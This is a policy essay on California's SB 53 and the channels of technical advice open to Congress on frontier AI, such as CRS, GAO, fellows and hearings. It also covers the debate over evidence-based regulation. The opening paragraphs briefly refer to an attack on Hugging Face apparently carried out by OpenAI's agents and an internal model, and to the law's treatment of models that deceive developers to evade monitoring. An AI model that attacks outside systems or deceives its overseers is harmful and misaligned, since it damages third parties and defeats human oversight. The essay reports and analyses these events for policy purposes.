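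This yearly review, which Lawfare presents as a way for the law to keep up with new capabilities, covers only the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. It doesn't cover the definition of a critical safety incident, which the experts had wanted the state to start narrow and widen as reports came in. After the Hugging Face attack, that omission looks like a mistake. The law counts a model deceiving its developer to get round monitoring as a critical safety incident only if the deception happened outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increased catastrophic risk. OpenAI could dispute whether the attack met these conditions.

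The law requires large developers to send California's emergency services office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. These summaries could cover systems like the internal research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. The office must keep the summaries confidential, so outsiders will find it hard to tell whether anyone acts on them.

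California might have passed a law even without the experts. Wiener introduced SB 53 in February 2025, before their first draft, though he said he was "closely monitoring" their work (Tech Policy Press, *California Signed a Landmark AI Safety Law*). He said the bill wrote into law voluntary commitments that developers had already made (Office of Senator Scott Wiener). The experts' report may have mattered most to Newsom, by letting him sign a second bill without seeming to reverse himself. His office called the law "responsive to the recommendations", but the three leaders of the study said only that it "moves us towards" their principles (California Governor's Office, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry*, 2025).

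### What Congress has instead

Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 to study technical subjects for its committees. A board with equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans oversaw the office, which produced about 750 studies. These usually set out several policies and their likely consequences without recommending one, much as Bengio suggested scientists should do for AI. In 1995 a new Republican majority stopped funding the office as part of a drive to cut Congress's own budget. Critics had also complained that its studies arrived too late to be useful.

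Such an office would struggle to keep up with AI today. At the rate AISI estimated in February 2026, the length of the hacking tasks a model can complete would grow about 34-fold during a two-year study, so a revived office would have to publish short updates as well as long studies. Congress never repealed the law that created the office, so reviving it would mainly take money.

The Congressional Research Service, which writes background papers for members and committees, is faster. It published its note on Executive Order 14409, which covers testing frontier models for hacking ability, five weeks after Trump signed the order. The note lists nine tasks in the order, with the agencies responsible and their deadlines. The service warns that federal systems holding sensitive details about models could attract attackers. It also asks whether Congress should keep testing voluntary or require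 it for some models, and leaves the answer to members.

The note is a good guide to the order, but it contains no test results. A member who read it would learn that companies could decline to take part, but not how dangerous the models of a company that declined might be. The note was also soon out of date, because the service published it on 9 July, two days before OpenAI's agents began attacking Hugging Face.

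Geoffrey Hinton, who gave a briefing in September 2026, shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks and has warned since 2023 that people could lose control of AI. A well-known scientist like him can tell legislators how worried he is and what he thinks they should do, which a neutral research service is not supposed to do. But a personal judgement is harder to check than a summary of a public document, and legislators who hear only one scientist may not realise how much others disagree.

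The Government Accountability Office comes closest to giving Congress its own measurements. Its audit of four AI platforms tested their safeguards directly, but the spring results weren't published until November. Hearings are quicker and leave a public record, but the committee chooses the witnesses, and each member usually has about five minutes for questions. In closed briefings, officials can discuss classified results, such as those from the NSA's tests, but members can't use them in public debate. Committees can also subpoena documents, which matters in inquiries like the Senate's into OpenAI.

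### Who pays the experts in the office

Members of Congress also get technical help from fellows, specialists who join an office for a year or so while an outside organisation pays them. Few offices could afford to hire such specialists themselves. TechCongress, the Horizon Institute for Public Service and the American Association for the Advancement of Science run such programmes. A fellow can read a system card the day it comes out and explain it to the member.

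In 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned about catastrophic risks from AI, was a major funder of Horizon. The foundation had also given money to OpenAI and had personal ties to Anthropic's leaders. Critics feared that the fellows would lead Congress to focus on distant dangers instead of present harms such as discrimination, and to prefer rules that large developers could meet more easily than their competitors. Politico later reported that technology companies, including Google and Microsoft, had helped pay for AI fellows through the science association.

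The programmes replied that their funders don't direct the fellows' work and that fellows answer to the offices they join. This is a reasonable defence against the charge that funders dictate advice, but it doesn't fully address selection, because a foundation can influence the advice Congress gets by paying for more people who share its concerns, even if it never speaks to them. Offices could reduce the problem by publishing who pays each fellow and by keeping fellows away from bills that directly affect a funder.

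Industry also has access without placing anyone in an office. Corporate Europe Observatory, which monitors lobbying, counted 97 meetings about AI that senior European Commission officials held in 2023. Companies and their associations took part in 84, civil society groups in 12 and academics in one. These figures come from *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, a summer 2026 essay by the head of the French think tank CeSIA. The balance in Washington may differ from that in Brussels, but if it is at all similar, removing the fellows would leave members of Congress more dependent on company lobbyists, who have a more direct interest in the outcome.

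### How much evidence is enough?

The California report is part of a wider argument about "evidence-based" AI policy. Bommasani and 19 co-authors, including the three leaders of the California study, wrote in the journal *Science* in 2025 that policy should be based on scientific evidence and help produce it. They support testing models before release, monitoring harm afterwards, requiring more disclosure about safety and protecting independent researchers.

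*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) warns that demanding a lot of proof before regulating leads governments to neglect new or rare risks, because there is less data on them than on harms that are easy to count. It points out that the tobacco and fossil fuel industries called for more research in order to delay regulation. AI developers are in a strong position to do the same, because they decide who can study their models and which results to publish, and so control much of the evidence a government would ask for.

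The two groups disagree less than it first appears, because both want laws that force more evidence into the open, and both draw on the history of tobacco and oil. Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, cites Casper and colleagues when he writes that the AI industry has clear interests of its own in AI policy. He worries less about proof than about how scientists can agree on what the evidence implies. Researchers produce evidence and Bengio's AI Safety Report summarises it, but when Bommasani wrote, before the UN panel existed, he saw no established process for reaching that agreement. He wanted NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, to create one.

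The main difference is over what to do in the meantime. The California experts advise officials to focus on *marginal risk*, the danger a model adds beyond that of existing technologies such as search engines. This sensibly keeps a state from banning a chatbot for repeating information found in textbooks. But marginal risk can be very hard to measure, as the inconclusive trial with 153 laboratory novices showed. A legislator who insisted on a clear answer would have to wait for a bigger trial.

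Casper and colleagues therefore have the stronger argument about deadlines, and Newsom's veto shows the danger they describe. He accepted that the risk was real, asked for more evidence, and a year later signed a law without compulsory audits. But a low standard of proof can also do harm, since a law based on a poor measure can burden harmless models and miss dangerous ones. The case for acting early is strongest for disclosure and incident reporting, because these rules impose a relatively light burden and can provide information that makes other rules less risky. Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, present SB 53 as a model of this kind of law, though Singer was also a lead writer of the report that informed it.

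### Research, translation or political will?

A rule requiring AI developers to disclose what people use their models for would probably do more than another thousand papers to help governments act on technical evidence. Developers have those records, but Bommasani notes that the public still knows very little about something so basic. The amount of research is not why governments act too little, as NeurIPS received more than 25,000 submissions in 2025. California's thresholds do support people who blame a lack of research, because the experts could not point to a test of dangerous capabilities reliable enough to write into law.

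Others think the research exists, but not in a form officials can use. The Swift Centre for Applied Forecasting ran a competition to address this. It gave entrants forecasts for five AI scenarios, on subjects such as autonomous weapons and employment, and a four-page template like those used to advise political leaders. Entrants had to set out a leader's main options and recommend one. The organiser had in mind an official with 15 minutes to read a brief and 48 hours to make a recommendation.

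The competition drew 29 entries, including one on British doctrine for autonomous weapons and another on preventing deaths from an outbreak that someone started with a chatbot's help. People with experience in national security, energy and AI policy judged them, and the organisers planned to take the best ones to decision-makers. The entries show that people can write such briefs, but not that the briefs change decisions. Researchers could test this by giving some officials a four-page brief and others the usual long report, then comparing what each group understood and recommended.

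The organiser also noted that a British think tank, the Centre for Policy Studies, has published similar reports for years but has far more influence when its Conservative allies are in government. If he is right, knowing the right people matters more than clear writing. California offers similar evidence. Its legislature copied sentences from a report of about 50 pages, probably because the governor had asked for the report and wanted a bill he could sign.

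The CeSIA essay argues that the obstacle is a lack of political will, since good safety practices already exist. It says that most senior policymakers have never had a serious conversation about catastrophic risk, and that American AI governance employs about 3.6 researchers for every advocate. It calls for far more meetings with the few hundred or thousand people who set policy, repeated by different organisations until policymakers absorb the message. Its author runs a think tank that does this work, and he says readers should discount his view accordingly.

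Some of his evidence is useful. His team searched 1,534 written submissions to the UN's dialogue on AI governance. The word "cyber" appeared in about a third of them, biological risk in about 2% and "superintelligence" in about 1%. But a word search can't show whether the writers were unaware of a risk or chose not to mention it. He describes around ten organisations that named no specific risk in their joint submission because they feared officials would dismiss it.

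His figures on Congress need more caution. He counts 40 current members who have publicly discussed loss of control or AI that matches human abilities, up from "a handful" in early 2023, and says the number doubles about every 5.5 months. That rate is too fast for the whole period. Even if only one member had spoken up at the start, reaching 40 about 41 months later would mean a doubling time of

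$$\frac{41}{\log_2 40}\approx 7.7\text{ months}$$

and a larger starting number would make it longer still. Interest in Congress has clearly grown, but talking about a danger is also a long way from voting for a law. By his own estimate, only about three members would push for safety at some cost to themselves.

Blaming a lack of political will risks circular reasoning, since anyone can do so whenever a government rejects a policy they like. The best evidence comes from cases where officials knew they had a workable option. One is screening synthetic DNA, which the US government first recommended 16 years ago but still requires only of researchers with federal funding. Another is legal protection for independent testers in California. A lack of will seems to explain these cases, and more research would probably have changed little. It is a less convincing explanation for capability thresholds,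 because even a determined legislator would have needed a test that worked.

Political will also matters after a law passes. Only California's attorney general can sue for the fines in SB 53. The essay's author thinks regulators have neglected Europe's social media law and fears they will do the same with its AI Act. From January 2027, California's emergency services office must publish yearly summaries of the incidents it has reviewed, and the attorney general must do the same for whistleblowers' reports. If the summaries are nearly empty, legislators will have to find out whether there was little to report or companies and their staff kept quiet.
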